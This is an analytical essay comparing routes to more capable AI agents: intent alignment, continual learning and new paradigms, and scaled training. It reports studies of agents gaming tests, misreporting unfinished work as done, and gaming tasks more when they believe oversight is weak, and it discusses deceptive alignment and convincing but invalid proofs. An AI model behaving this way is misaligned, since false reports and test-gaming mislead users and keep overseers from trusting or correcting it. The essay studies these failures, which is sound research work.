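# Better alignment or a new cognitive paradigm: which is the likelier route to more capable AI agents?

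## What the question means and how it could be answered

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor and a command line, so it can carry out a task over many steps instead of answering a single question. Agents now work on software for hours unsupervised. But they also stop early, cheat on tests, misreport what they did, and start each job having learned nothing from the last one. Researchers disagree about what causes these failures, and so about what would make agents more capable. Some would correct the goals that agents pursue. Others think agents need a way of learning or thinking that language models don't have. Still others expect current training methods to be enough if developers keep scaling them up.

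Suppose a developer tells an agent to convert a program from C to Rust. The agent rewrites some of the functions and leaves the rest calling the old C code. It runs the tests, which pass because the old code still works, and wrongly reports that the conversion is complete.

The case is made up, but its parts are ordinary. *CodeMeepo* (2026), a paper on automating such conversions, calls the result a "silently unfinished port". *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 20 whole-program conversions. Only 28 of 520 attempts passed all the checks, and the failures included half-done work of this kind. In the case study *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent failed to carry over 100 of 331 instructions. Six of these failures were due to bad code, and most of the others were instructions the agent overlooked even though the researchers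 had supplied them. As for the cheerful report at the end, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them.

One diagnosis of the half-converted program is that the agent could have converted the remaining functions but did not try, because its training had left it aiming at a result that looked finished. The alignment route generalises this diagnosis and holds that correcting what agents aim at would add more capability than changing how they learn or think. A second diagnosis, which leads to the paradigm route, is that the agent could not do it. Keeping track of a large, unfamiliar program for hours, and getting better at it along the way as a new employee does, may take machinery that today's language models lack.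 A third diagnosis, which leads to the same-recipe route, is that the agent had met too few long conversions in training, and that more training of the present sort, with better software around the model, will fix the problem. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a similar real case and attributes it to a mix of alignment and capability issues.

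### Building and training an agent

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing and code, storing what it learns in billions of numbers called weights. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a set of automatic tests, another language model with a marking scheme, or a person. The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model, so users' corrections do not change the weights.

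Everything the agent needs to know about its current task must fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. A separate program, the harness, manages this text. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, stores notes and controls what the model receives at each step. When the window fills up, many harnesses replace earlier text with a summary. Hong and colleagues ran two GPT models in the Codex harness and the other six models in Claude Code, so each score measures the combination of a model and a harness.

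A well-known weakness of reinforcement learning is that the grader measures something near the task, and the model learns to satisfy the grader. Reward hacking means scoring well on a test or grader without doing the task behind it. This gap can be wide in program conversion. The natural test is to record what the old program does and check that the new one does the same. But the old program always passes such tests, so an agent that returns it unchanged gets full marks, however many tests are added. In the experiment by Hong and colleagues, 30 runs passed every behavioural test but failed a separate audit of whether the program had been converted. (In five of these, the agent had written Rust but copied the C so literally that the audit did not count it.) The agents never saw the tests, so the figure reflects a flaw in the grader more than deliberate exploitation of it. But if a developer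 trained a model against that grader alone, doing nothing would earn the highest reward available, and training would strengthen whatever led the model to do nothing.

Pretraining may contribute too. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) describes a tension between the incentive to perform, which pretraining establishes, and the constraints that alignment methods add later. It argues that models caught between the two can exploit cues in unintended ways. Behaviour learned this way need not be automatic. *Why do models task game* found that whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed its tasks depended on its apparent beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability, and whether partial success would earn points. The models in that investigation also kept optimising after a user had told them that the work was closed, so their gaming was not just excessive obedience.

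### Alignment, paradigm, capability

"Alignment" has several meanings, and the alignment route is plausible only if the word means that a system follows the intentions of the person who set the task. It can also mean that the system holds good values, or that it is trustworthy enough to deploy. An agent can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. An agent that diligently converts a fraudster's software follows intent but has poor values, and a well-meaning agent that sometimes deletes the wrong directory is not fit to deploy. Of the three meanings, only the first bears directly on the half-converted program. Unless the text says otherwise, "alignment" below means intent alignment, the degree to which an agent tries to do what the person who set the task meant.

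Even intent divides into what a person said and what the person wanted. In one case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 programming sessions, a developer asked an agent to re-verify a piece of work item by item and confirm that the feature was functionally complete. The agent answered that all ten tasks were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it immediately gave an error because the database lacked a column. The agent met neither the explicit request to verify the work nor the developer's obvious wish for a feature that worked.

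The word "tries" separates alignment from capability. If alignment meant only that a system does what its user wants, a chess program would become better aligned with every game it learned to win, building a faster chip would count as alignment research, and the alignment route would be true by definition. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) offers a more precise test. It defines a model as intent misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. Failures caused by inability therefore don't count, and the test doesn't require a theory of what the model secretly wants. The paper applied this definition to Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI whose name is now used for the current harness. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote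 worse code than it was able to write, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

"New paradigm" is at least as flexible a term. The smallest change it covers is adding a memory to a language model, so that the agent keeps what it learned on one job for the next. A larger change is a new training method, for instance one that lets the weights change while the system is in use; researchers call lasting improvement of this sort continual learning. The largest is replacing language models altogether, perhaps with a system built around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change and what an action would do to it. If a file of notes counts as a new paradigm, the paradigm route has already won, whereas someone who counts only a full replacement could watch agents gain a working long-term memory and still say the existing approach had been enough.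 An added memory is therefore a borderline case, and saying what changed matters more than deciding which side gets the credit.

Capability also needs to be distinguished from usefulness. METR (2025), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about one hour, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Yet in METR's own randomised trial, which included many tasks of about an hour, AI tools slowed developers down. METR hypothesised that automatic scoring explains part of the gap. Much recent reinforcement learning relies on automatic graders, so one would expect models to do better on tasks that can be graded this way, and much real work cannot be. The models have changed a great deal since then, but this is still a reason to be cautious about test scores.

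An agent's honesty also affects its usefulness without changing its success rate. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately, or finish a task and describe it wrongly. In the cases they traced, users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out a false claim. If two agents each complete 40% of their tasks but only one says which 40%, that agent is far more useful. Better alignment might produce this difference without changing any benchmark score. Whether this counts as "more capable" depends on how the term is defined, and the definition will matter when evidence from tests and evidence from workplaces seem to disagree.

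### Telling the diagnoses apart

In a long 2025 exchange on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter argued that language models knew a great deal but were very bad at doing things. They made terrible decisions when running a vending machine business and struggled with a Pokémon game meant for children. The commenter said that people increasingly described such failures of agency as failures of alignment, which might be right or might be an excuse, and admitted to being confused about how the two differed. A model with no lasting motivation would seem to lack both agency and alignment. But a pure failure of alignment ought to look like competent pursuit of the wrong thing. Losing at Pokémon hardly fits that description. Cheating on programming tests fits it to a degree, unless models cheat because they cannot write the code.

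Some replies took the same-recipe view, arguing that it was too early to call the failures fundamental because developers had barely trained models on such games and reinforcement learning with tools had only begun to work in late 2024. Another participant suggested that all capability comes from getting things to align with one another, which makes the alignment route true by definition but uninformative. I think the commenter's best point was that two popular beliefs prop each other up. People who hold both can explain any result, because they attribute poor performance to unsolved alignment hiding the agents' ability and good behaviour to the agents being too weak to misbehave.

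A factor limits agents to the extent that changing it alone raises their success. In the example of the half-converted program, with the same agent, harness and time, the agent's aims were a limit if changing them alone would get the remaining functions converted. Its memory was a limit if improving that alone would do so. Both can be true of one failure, since either change might be enough, or neither might work without the other.

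Some failures belong to neither heading. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split the errors of several models from mid-2025 into a systematic part, where the model goes wrong in the same way each time, and a part that varies from one attempt to the next:

error = bias² + variance

They define incoherence as variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every error is systematic, to 1, when the errors are random. On every kind of task they tried, incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. An agent that converts the whole program on Tuesday and half of it on Wednesday can do the task at least some of the time, and shows no sign of consistently pursuing a different goal. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a reply on LessWrong, proposes sorting such failures by which changes fix them, which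 applies the counterfactual definition. One change is to show the model the relevant information again just before it decides, and the other is to give it a way to ask for more. Only a failure that persists through both changes counts as a gap in the model's values. The post predicts that few will, though there is no result yet to confirm this.

Controlled experiments come closest to that definition because the experimenter changes something and compares the outcomes. Benchmark results and field observations mostly record failures, so they can show where and how often agents fall short, but not which change would help. Forecasts are furthest from the definition because they are judgments about changes nobody has made yet.

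### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. Let *a* be the share of tasks that lie within a model's ability, and *d* the share of those tasks that it carries through as asked. Then

success = *a* × *d*

With *a* = 0.65 and *d* = 0.615, the agent succeeds on 40% of its tasks. Raising *d* to 1 would lift success to 65%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Raising *a* to 1, with *d* unchanged, would lift it to 61.5%, a gain of about 21.5 points. The remaining 13.5 points require improving both, because they come from tasks that the agent can't do and wouldn't have carried through even if it could.

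So the alignment route comes out slightly ahead, and it does so for a simple reason. Perfecting *d* gains *a*(1 − *d*) and perfecting *a* gains *d*(1 − *a*); the difference between them is *a* − *d*. Whichever factor is lower is the better one to perfect. The success rate by itself gives no clue which that is:

| *a* | *d* | Success now | With perfect *d* | With perfect *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
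| 0.65 | 0.615 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.615 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Even in this toy model, a low *a* does not favour the paradigm route over the same-recipe route, because raising *a* may take a new paradigm or merely more of the same training. Anything that stops an able agent from finishing lowers *d*, including lapses and incoherence, so the gain from perfect *d* is an upper limit on what better aims could add.

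The larger problem is that *a* and *d* are not independent. The rates can still be multiplied, but the result can't reliably predict what would happen if one of them changed. Hong and colleagues report a real chain of this kind. Of 520 runs, 340 passed the audit, 88 of those passed every behavioural test, and 28 of those survived an hour's attack by each of six other agents. The three rates correctly multiply to 5.4%. If every run passed the audit and the later rates held, the final figure would be 8.2%. But the runs that now fail the audit probably come from weaker models or harder programs, and there is no reason to expect them to do as well on the tests as the runs that pass.

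In agents, *d* may rise or fall as *a* rises. Redwood Research finds that models misbehave more often near the limit of their ability, so on a fixed set of tasks a rise in *a* may also raise *d*. That gain will look like better conduct even though nobody changed the agent's aims. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* found the reverse in Codex, where the gap between what the model could write and what it did write after a buggy prompt grew with model size. Training makes *a* and *d* even harder to separate, because practice at finishing long program conversions teaches an agent both to persist and to convert programs.

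Researchers cannot observe *a* directly either, so they estimate it by elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model can already give by using better instructions, more attempts or some further training. If they elicit badly, they count tasks the model could have done as beyond it. This makes *a* look too low and *d* too high, and the error favours the paradigm and same-recipe routes. If their instructions give away part of the solution, they have supplied some of the ability themselves, and the error favours the alignment route.

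## Arguments that better alignment would make agents more capable

Most of the arguments for the alignment route come from essays and forum posts. If sound, some would show that better alignment lets an agent do more, and others that it lets people make more use of the agent. The best opposing argument is that even if bad aims are what holds agents back, correcting those aims is not the quick way to make them more capable.

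### Unstated intent

Someone who asks an agent to convert a program from C to Rust rarely adds that the new version should read the old configuration files, or that colleagues will have to maintain it. An experienced engineer would assume both. drctnlly_crrct, in *AI Alignment as Essential Component of Capability, Not Constraint*, summarises an essay of December 2025 called *Alignment is capability*, which starts from gaps of this kind. Its argument runs:

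1. Almost every task that people give a language model depends on human values, culture and assumptions that the instructions leave out.
2. A model that misses these does the task less well, however high it scores on benchmarks.
3. So a model that misses them is less capable, and alignment is part of capability.

The essay adds that such a model is not maximally useful and therefore, by definition, not AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do whatever people can do). That definition is too strict, since it would also exclude any slow or expensive model, and no human expert would meet it.

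It is hard to dispute that tasks depend on unstated assumptions, but an agent can miss one in two ways. It may never work out that the user needs the old configuration files, or it may work this out and ignore the need because no test covers it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* counts a model as misaligned only if it can tell what the user wants, so the first agent lacks an ability but is not misaligned. The argument therefore establishes that understanding people is part of being capable, which supporters of all three routes can accept. More training of the present kind might improve this understanding, and so might a memory of what the same user wanted last time. The argument favours the alignment route only if agents often know what people want and do something else.

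The essay treats work at OpenAI and Anthropic as a test of its claim and argues that the comparison favours Anthropic. Defending the essay in an exchange with godelski on Hacker News, GavCo said that Anthropic bases alignment on giving the model a coherent self-image that fits human culture and values. Anthropic described this character in a long text known as the soul document. *How political blinders hinder thought* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 had won close to universal praise, especially for its personality and alignment, and that the soul document seemed to be a big part of the reason. OpenAI, by contrast, trained GPT-4o on feedback from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its website, and the model became so flattering that the company had to roll back an update. *OpenAI’s myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, an angry post written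 in an afternoon, lists this as the first of three such failures.

Both stories are about whether people liked how a model behaved, not whether it could do more. More basically, a comparison of two companies can't show which of their differences caused a gap in their results. Anthropic and OpenAI also differ in training data, computing power, harnesses and customers, and any of these could explain a gap as well as alignment could.

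Greater capability may also improve alignment. *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* discusses a test in which a model trades on inside information but stops once it knows that it isn't supposed to, and predicts that greater capability will reduce this kind of misalignment. If so, a more capable model will look better aligned simply because it understands the situation better.

Redwood Research passes on reports from some users that Codex, OpenAI's agent, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models do but is less competent at tasks that are loosely specified or hard to check. These reports fit the essay's comparison badly. Codex is the better-aligned but less capable agent if alignment means honest reporting. If alignment instead means understanding a loose request, Anthropic's models are ahead in both alignment and capability, but only because the same skill is counted as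 both. The reports are hearsay about one generation of models, but they show that which of two agents ranks as better aligned can depend on the definition of alignment.

The essay's claim is narrower than its title, because it describes alignment as what capability is "at sufficient depth", so benchmark scores could still rise without any gain in alignment. It also dismisses one danger, arguing that nobody trains models for it. GavCo explained that this covered only deceptive alignment, in which a model fakes good aims during training. godelski replied that developers do train for deception, without meaning to. No formula measures truth or fluency, and graders can't penalise errors they don't notice, so training rewards both good answers and answers that deceive the grader.

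### Work that looks right

In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, Abram Demski (2025) uses "slop", which usually refers to low-quality text and images that AI produces in bulk, to describe flawed mathematics he got from AI models in his own research. When he asked a model for a new proof, he would get something that looked plausible but, on close reading, assumed the claim it was meant to prove in one of its steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and the holes took longer to find with o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI.

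Demski was puzzled that these models reached the conclusion of a proof through an invalid step. He expected a model that has read many proofs to write mostly valid steps and then fail to reach the conclusion. The models seemed to produce convincing text rather than correct text whenever the two conflicted, and Demski says he doesn't know why.

He starts from the premise that current training elicits convincing answers at the expense of true ones. Convincing errors waste the time of people who check the work and mislead people who don't, which harms AI safety research as much as capabilities research. So work that reduces slop should help both. He adds that models might already be useful in some technical branches of safety research if they were less likely to make up false proofs. This argument fits the alignment route because it supposes that models already have much of the ability and that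 something other than inability keeps people from using it.

Claude 3.5 and o1 date from 2024, and their successors are far better at mathematics, where developers can often check answers automatically. Demski noted that he could always ask for a machine-checkable proof and count it as a failure if the model didn't produce one. The pattern may be more persistent where answers can't be checked this way. Redwood Research, writing mainly about Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, finds that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. It suspects that this has partly different causes from apparent-success-seeking, its term for a tendency to make work look successful whether or not it is.

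A commenter on Demski's post objected that an AI that produces slop is just an AI that doesn't work very well. A model that contains a lot of knowledge but gives flattering, empty answers is mediocre in practice, and its hidden ability makes no difference unless it is scheming, a case the post had set aside. The commenter also asked why such an AI would be any good at improving itself, since its ideas for self-improvement should sound good but fail, just as its ideas for safety do.

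Demski answered that convincingness has been growing faster than truthfulness, and that this claim doesn't assume a brilliant AI hidden inside. In self-improvement, researchers can quickly test whether an idea helps now and discard it if it doesn't, but checking its long-run effects is much harder. A sloppy AI can therefore be useful when feedback is quick but mislead researchers when it is slow. Demski had watched a developer try a tool that builds whole applications from a prompt. The developer called it magic after a few simple examples, but grew less excited with each hour and concluded that the tool had been tuned to the examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks before disappointing them, with the underlying weakness still unfixed.

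The commenter is right about what a user gets today, since someone who needs a valid proof gains nothing from knowledge the model doesn't use in its answer. But "mediocre in effect" doesn't explain the cause, and the choice between routes depends on it. If training has taught a model to prefer convincing steps to valid ones, changing what training rewards could bring a quick gain, but the change would accomplish little if the model can't tell valid steps from convincing ones.

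Demski's post is also less of a case for alignment than it first appears. He thinks "coherence" is a more precise word than "aligned" for what sloppy models lack. A coherent model would use what it knows in one context wherever else it applies, correct its mistakes instead of rationalising them, and know the limits of its knowledge. He doesn't believe scaling up current methods will be enough to produce such a model. In a story illustrating his hopes, a new technique makes a model's knowledge available in almost every context where it is relevant, and replaces the current way of training reasoning models. So although he sees the problem much as advocates of the alignment route do, the solution he hopes for looks more like a new paradigm.

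The discussion that followed was mainly about whether anyone can reduce slop without speeding up AI in general. One participant imagined work that would bring useful safety research forward by three days and dangerous capabilities by one. The critic thought the ratio would be one to one, arguing that the main thing dangerous AI still lacks is the ability to form correct, coherent understandings of complex systems, and that removing slop amounts to providing that ability. This argument gives anyone worried about safety a reason to hesitate about reducing slop. It also supports Demski's view of capability, since it implies that removing slop is the main thing stronger AI requires, though it also implies that "alignment" is a poor name for that work.

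### Trust and delegation

According to the trust argument, people won't give a long or valuable task to an agent whose aims they doubt. An agent can only do the tasks it gets, so agents with better aims would do more.

According to a one-line notice beside the summary by drctnlly_crrct, a Harvard Business Review study found that only 6% of companies fully trust AI agents to run core business processes on their own. This secondhand figure carries little weight by itself, and it doesn't isolate doubts about agents' aims, because a company may distrust an agent that has good aims but makes mistakes. Demski, for example, often stopped reading models' answers because the proofs were bad, regardless of the models' aims.

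Even if the premises hold, the conclusion is mainly about the use of agents rather than their ability. Suppose a bank lets an agent draft payments but not send them, then allows it to do both after a favourable audit. The agent is now more useful to the bank but has no more ability than before, because its weights, tools and success rate on any given task have not changed. Greater use could raise ability indirectly if the developer trained later models on records of the new work, but that gain would come from ordinary additional training.

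Trust in an agent can also grow without any change in its aims. Demski's developer trusted the application-builder most in the first hour, when he knew least about it, and a more persuasive tool would have kept that trust for longer. The argument therefore depends on justified trust. Demski describes a line of research that tries to define trust as one agent having no wish to modify how another makes decisions. Few users would say they trust any of their current agents in this sense. Demski thinks that if researchers could work out when such trust in an AI is justified, they would have a formal target for alignment.

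### The claim that alignment limits everything

A contributor to LessWrong has taken the idea much further, proposing that the constraint is always alignment and never capability. The examples come mostly from outside AI. Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish, but the hard part of medicine is hitting exactly what needs treatment, which often means finding out what that is. Students do reasonably well in exams on what they have studied, but much of what they study is the wrong material. The contributor argues that when a hard problem persists, people usually have powerful enough means but don't know precisely enough where to direct them. On this view, AI agents are another powerful means and need better direction.

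A reply in the same thread applied the thesis to a case closer to agents. A language model with access to a database could in principle run an entire website without anyone writing code for it, but the site would work only until a visitor persuaded the model to rewrite the database.

Because the thesis is a claim about everything, a single counterexample would defeat it, and fusion power looks like one. Engineers have known for decades that they want a reactor that delivers more power than it consumes, and the difficulty has been building one. A defender could answer that the magnets and the plasma are not yet properly aligned with each other. But if confining a plasma counts as alignment, the thesis is again true by definition, and it can't help anyone choose between training an agent's aims and giving it a better memory.

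A weaker version of the argument is still defensible. In this version, the usual limit on AI is a grader that captures only part of the task, as in program conversion. If so, agents should improve sharply when trained by the same method with a much better grader. If they still lost track of large programs, something other than the training target would be limiting them.

Using the word "alignment" loosely also causes practical problems. *What just happened?* argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the concept of "alignment research" towards boosting capabilities. Whether or not that is true, a company that counts every improvement in usefulness as alignment will always find that alignment increases usefulness, without learning which kind of work produced the improvement.

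### Why errors of aim may be harder to correct

The arguments so far assume that developers could improve alignment if they tried. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), a post written at the AI company Goodfire that grew out of a LessWrong discussion, gives a reason to doubt this. Its central claim is that feedback from the world corrects a capable system's errors in pursuing its goals, but nothing comparable corrects errors in the goals themselves.

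Part of the difference appears during training. Almost any training makes a model somewhat more capable, even if the developer sets it up wrong. In the post's example, a developer means to train a model on weather data but accidentally uses the Spanish Wikipedia. The model may do poorly on weather, but it will still know more than before. Mistakes in training a model's aims have no similar benefit. If human raters reward agreeableness more than sincerity, training selects an agreeable model over a sincere one.

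The rest of the difference appears when the model is at work. Suppose training has left a model with a false hunch that answers to problems with logarithms start with the digit 2. When the model uses the hunch to design a bridge, its calculations are inconsistent or the simulated bridge does badly in a storm. Because it wants a working design, it finds the error and ignores the hunch on the next attempt. Now suppose training meant to instil kindness has also left a model with a desire to make people dependent on it. The model may notice this desire, but the desire doesn't cause errors in its calculations, and whether the model resists it depends on what else it wants. The post compares this with human evolution. A student whose adrenaline spikes in a maths exam tries to calm down because the spike gets in the way of something the student wants, but people who use contraception feel no need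 to correct their desires to suit the "goal" of reproduction.

A model that wanted to have the aims its trainers intended would look for errors in its own aims. The post accepts that this could happen, but points out that the trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to override the model's other desires.

The post is about human values in general, and intent alignment is a narrower target. Anyone can check whether a converted program runs without the old C code, but whether the agent corrects a failure depends on its goal. An agent trying to produce a working Rust program will remove a hidden call to the C code, while one trying to pass the tests will treat the call as part of the solution and get no feedback from its environment that this is wrong. The user discovers the fault later, after deleting the C files, and the model changes only if the developer hears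 about it and trains a new version. Correcting a mistaken goal therefore depends on a slow process involving users and developers, and convincing work makes it slower by delaying discovery.

Self-correction also supports the case for alignment, because a model that corrects its own mistakes gets better at whatever it is aiming for. If it aims for work that looks finished, it gets better at making work look finished and loses much of the benefit of the feedback that real-world results already provide.

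*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* reviews earlier essays on both sides of this dispute, from Nate Soares's 2022 warning that capabilities would generalise further than alignment to Beren Millidge's case for the reverse. The optimists argue that a robust motive, such as obedience, can guide a system in many different situations, while the pessimists question whether the system really has that motive or only one that looked like it in training. The review attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy AI systems will have and how closely people will supervise them, and its own conclusion is mostly pessimistic. On that analysis, the pessimists' objection should be weak for an assistant whose user reads every line and stronger for an agent that works alone for hours.

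Some evidence suggests that developers can correct aims faster than the objection implies. *Alignment will happen by default* cites Cundy and Gleave (2025), who rewarded a model according to a lie detector that reads its internal activity, and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. Anthropic used AI agents as automated alignment researchers on ten common failures, including deception and flattery. The agents' methods improved scores on safety benchmarks while preserving capability, and the best of them still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. But the alignment route promises to increase capability, not just preserve it, and none of this shows that the corrected aims hold in long, unsupervised work. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examines a version of that problem. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on invented documents about misaligned AI made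 it behave worse, and that documents about aligned AI might do the opposite. They had not tested whether these effects last through the later training of the largest models or carry over to realistic agent tasks.

If the objection is right, alignment could be what limits agents and still be the slower route to better ones. The toy model from the worked example shows how. Take the agent with *a* (ability) at 0.80 and *d* (follow-through) at 0.50, which succeeds on 40% of its tasks and has far more to gain from perfect aims than from perfect ability. But suppose a year's work can raise *a* by 0.05 or *d* by 0.02. The work on ability brings success to 42.5% and the work on aims brings it to 41.6%. In general, an improvement in aims adds more than an improvement in ability only if

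Δ*d* / *d* > Δ*a* / *a*

that is, only if it is the larger of the two in proportion to the starting level. A developer in a hurry would work on ability, year after year, although aims were the greater limit. With *d* stuck at 0.50, however, even perfect ability would leave the agent failing half its tasks, and from then on the slow route would be the only one left.

The objection may also overstate how well abilities correct themselves. The model that found its mistake about logarithms did so during a single job. Its weights are frozen, so it will start the next job with the same mistaken assumption unless the harness saves a note or the developer retrains it.

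## Arguments that agents need a new way of learning or thinking

Many supporters of a new paradigm start by arguing that agents, unlike most employees, don't learn from a mistake made in one job and so repeat it in the next. They disagree about what else is missing. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. The better-known advocates mostly make narrower claims, and each gives a different explanation of why more training wouldn't close the gap.

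### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for continual learning in an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building small tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. Language models should excel at these jobs, which are short and begin and end with text, but he rated them five out of ten. His main complaint was that they didn't get better over time. His human editors became very good because they noticed small things, thought about what the audience liked and changed how they worked. Within a session, a model does start to make good suggestions after Patel has rejected its first few paragraphs and shown it his own, but it loses what it learned about his taste when the session ends.

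He compares writing better prompts to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing instructions for the next, who reads them and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns the instrument this way, however good the instructions become.

Patel thinks more training of the current kind could make a model better at editing in general, but he doubts that it could make one better at working for him, because someone would have to build a practice environment for each small part of his editors' work. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) reproduces a dilemma he later drew from this. AI companies now pay for environments that train models to use web browsers and build financial spreadsheets. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't close if they won't. But a model that starts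 with more skills has less to learn on the job, and a company may well want one that can use a spreadsheet this year even if a later model could teach itself.

Developers have a technical reason not to keep training a model after release. Transformer's magazine article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a neural network spreads everything it knows across the same weights, so adjusting them to fit new material overwrites old material. Researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. The brain seems to avoid it by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, and changing another, the neocortex, slowly. Developers can partly remedy the problem by mixing old data in with the new, or by leaving the main weights alone and training a small set of extra ones. The extra weights can amend what a model knows, but they can't teach it an entirely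 different subject. Continued training also carries a security risk, because a model that learned from all its users would learn from the ones trying to corrupt it.

### Remembering more and getting better

The usual reply is that an agent can learn without changing its weights. Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could take in about 25 novels' worth of text at once, and a harness can store far more in files and search them when needed. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in the same article that models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. He may be right, but he is then granting that models lack this ability and disputing only how much that matters.

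Patel answers that summaries leave out too much. Even in programming, where most of what matters is already text, he has seen Claude Code undo an optimisation he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary had left out the reason for the optimisation. A longer context window or better notes would fix that particular failure.

Whether they would fix the larger problem depends on what people mean by learning. Suppose an agent that converts programs for one firm makes a note that the firm's error codes are unusual, then reads the note before the next job and gets the codes right. It has remembered something, but getting better at the job would mean that by the tenth program it plans the work differently, spots trouble sooner and needs fewer attempts, even on problems that no note describes. Notes can help with that, but they don't replace practice, just as a textbook doesn't for a surgeon.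 A bigger memory would supply little of what Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thinks human-level learning requires. He told Transformer that a system capable of it would have to collect its own training data from its experience, work out what problem it was facing, and absorb new material without losing the old.

Frequent retraining has the opposite weakness. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short post by a Claude Code user, imagines that Anthropic collects successful coding sessions and trains a new model on them every month. Each model would understand programming better than the last, but its record of what it had done on the current job and what it was about to do next would still exist only in the context window. People keep improving their general understanding and can also recall particular events in order, with more detail for the events that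 mattered. The post describes the unsolved problem as compressing experience into understanding indefinitely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied in more depth in a comment on Patel's essay. His best guess is that people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjusting. Reinforcement learning could teach a model in the same way, using users' feedback and the model's own judgement of the outcome. It would currently work worse because models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt thinks both are differences of degree and are already shrinking. He thinks ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcasting chores, but that nobody has yet packaged it as an easy feature.

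Greenblatt also doubted that learning was the main limit on most useful tasks. Agents in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer given three hours, which is too little time to learn much about a job, so the agents must have been failing for other reasons. This argument has probably weakened, because agents now take on much longer work, and the longer a job lasts, the more of a person's advantage comes from what they learned while doing it.

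### Learning from less

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, shares Patel's view of continual learning. In his interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that a human being is not an AGI if that means having every skill from the start. He could imagine a superintelligence as an exceptionally able 15-year-old who knows little but can go out and learn any profession. But he thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalise far worse than people.

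Sutskever describes a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises and introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points that out, it apologises again and brings back the first. Yet the same models do very well on hard tests. To explain this, Sutskever imagines two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every known problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but models are a more extreme version of the first. He suspects that companies make matters worse by designing reinforcement learning environments with the public benchmarks in mind. Adding environments would prepare models for more kinds of task, but wouldn't make them learn like the second student.

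One objection is that people only appear to learn from little data because evolution has already done much of the learning. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors practised for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, though our ancestors had no practice at either, so he concludes that people have better learning machinery. He takes this as proof that such machinery is possible. He says he has ideas about how it works but can't discuss them, so outsiders can't assess them, and he heads a company that is betting on finding a solution. He also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, which could make the machinery harder to copy than it looks.

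Greenblatt estimates in his comment that a brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and he expects training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. If a model could learn as much from each example as the best people do, with the same amount of computing as a brain, existing hardware would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost immediately. He expects companies to automate AI research before they achieve such efficient learning, by using far more data and practice and by copying what one model learns to every user. Three thousand lifetimes of inefficient practice may be enough to learn a skill that many jobs share, but slow learning remains a handicap in work specific to one firm, because nobody has that much experience of working there.

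### Ideas that may be missing

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues more generally that a strong mind probably requires a number of ideas about algorithms. In his view, evolution found these ideas through an enormous search, humans have found only a few of them, and the performance of current systems is not strong evidence that those systems already have the rest.

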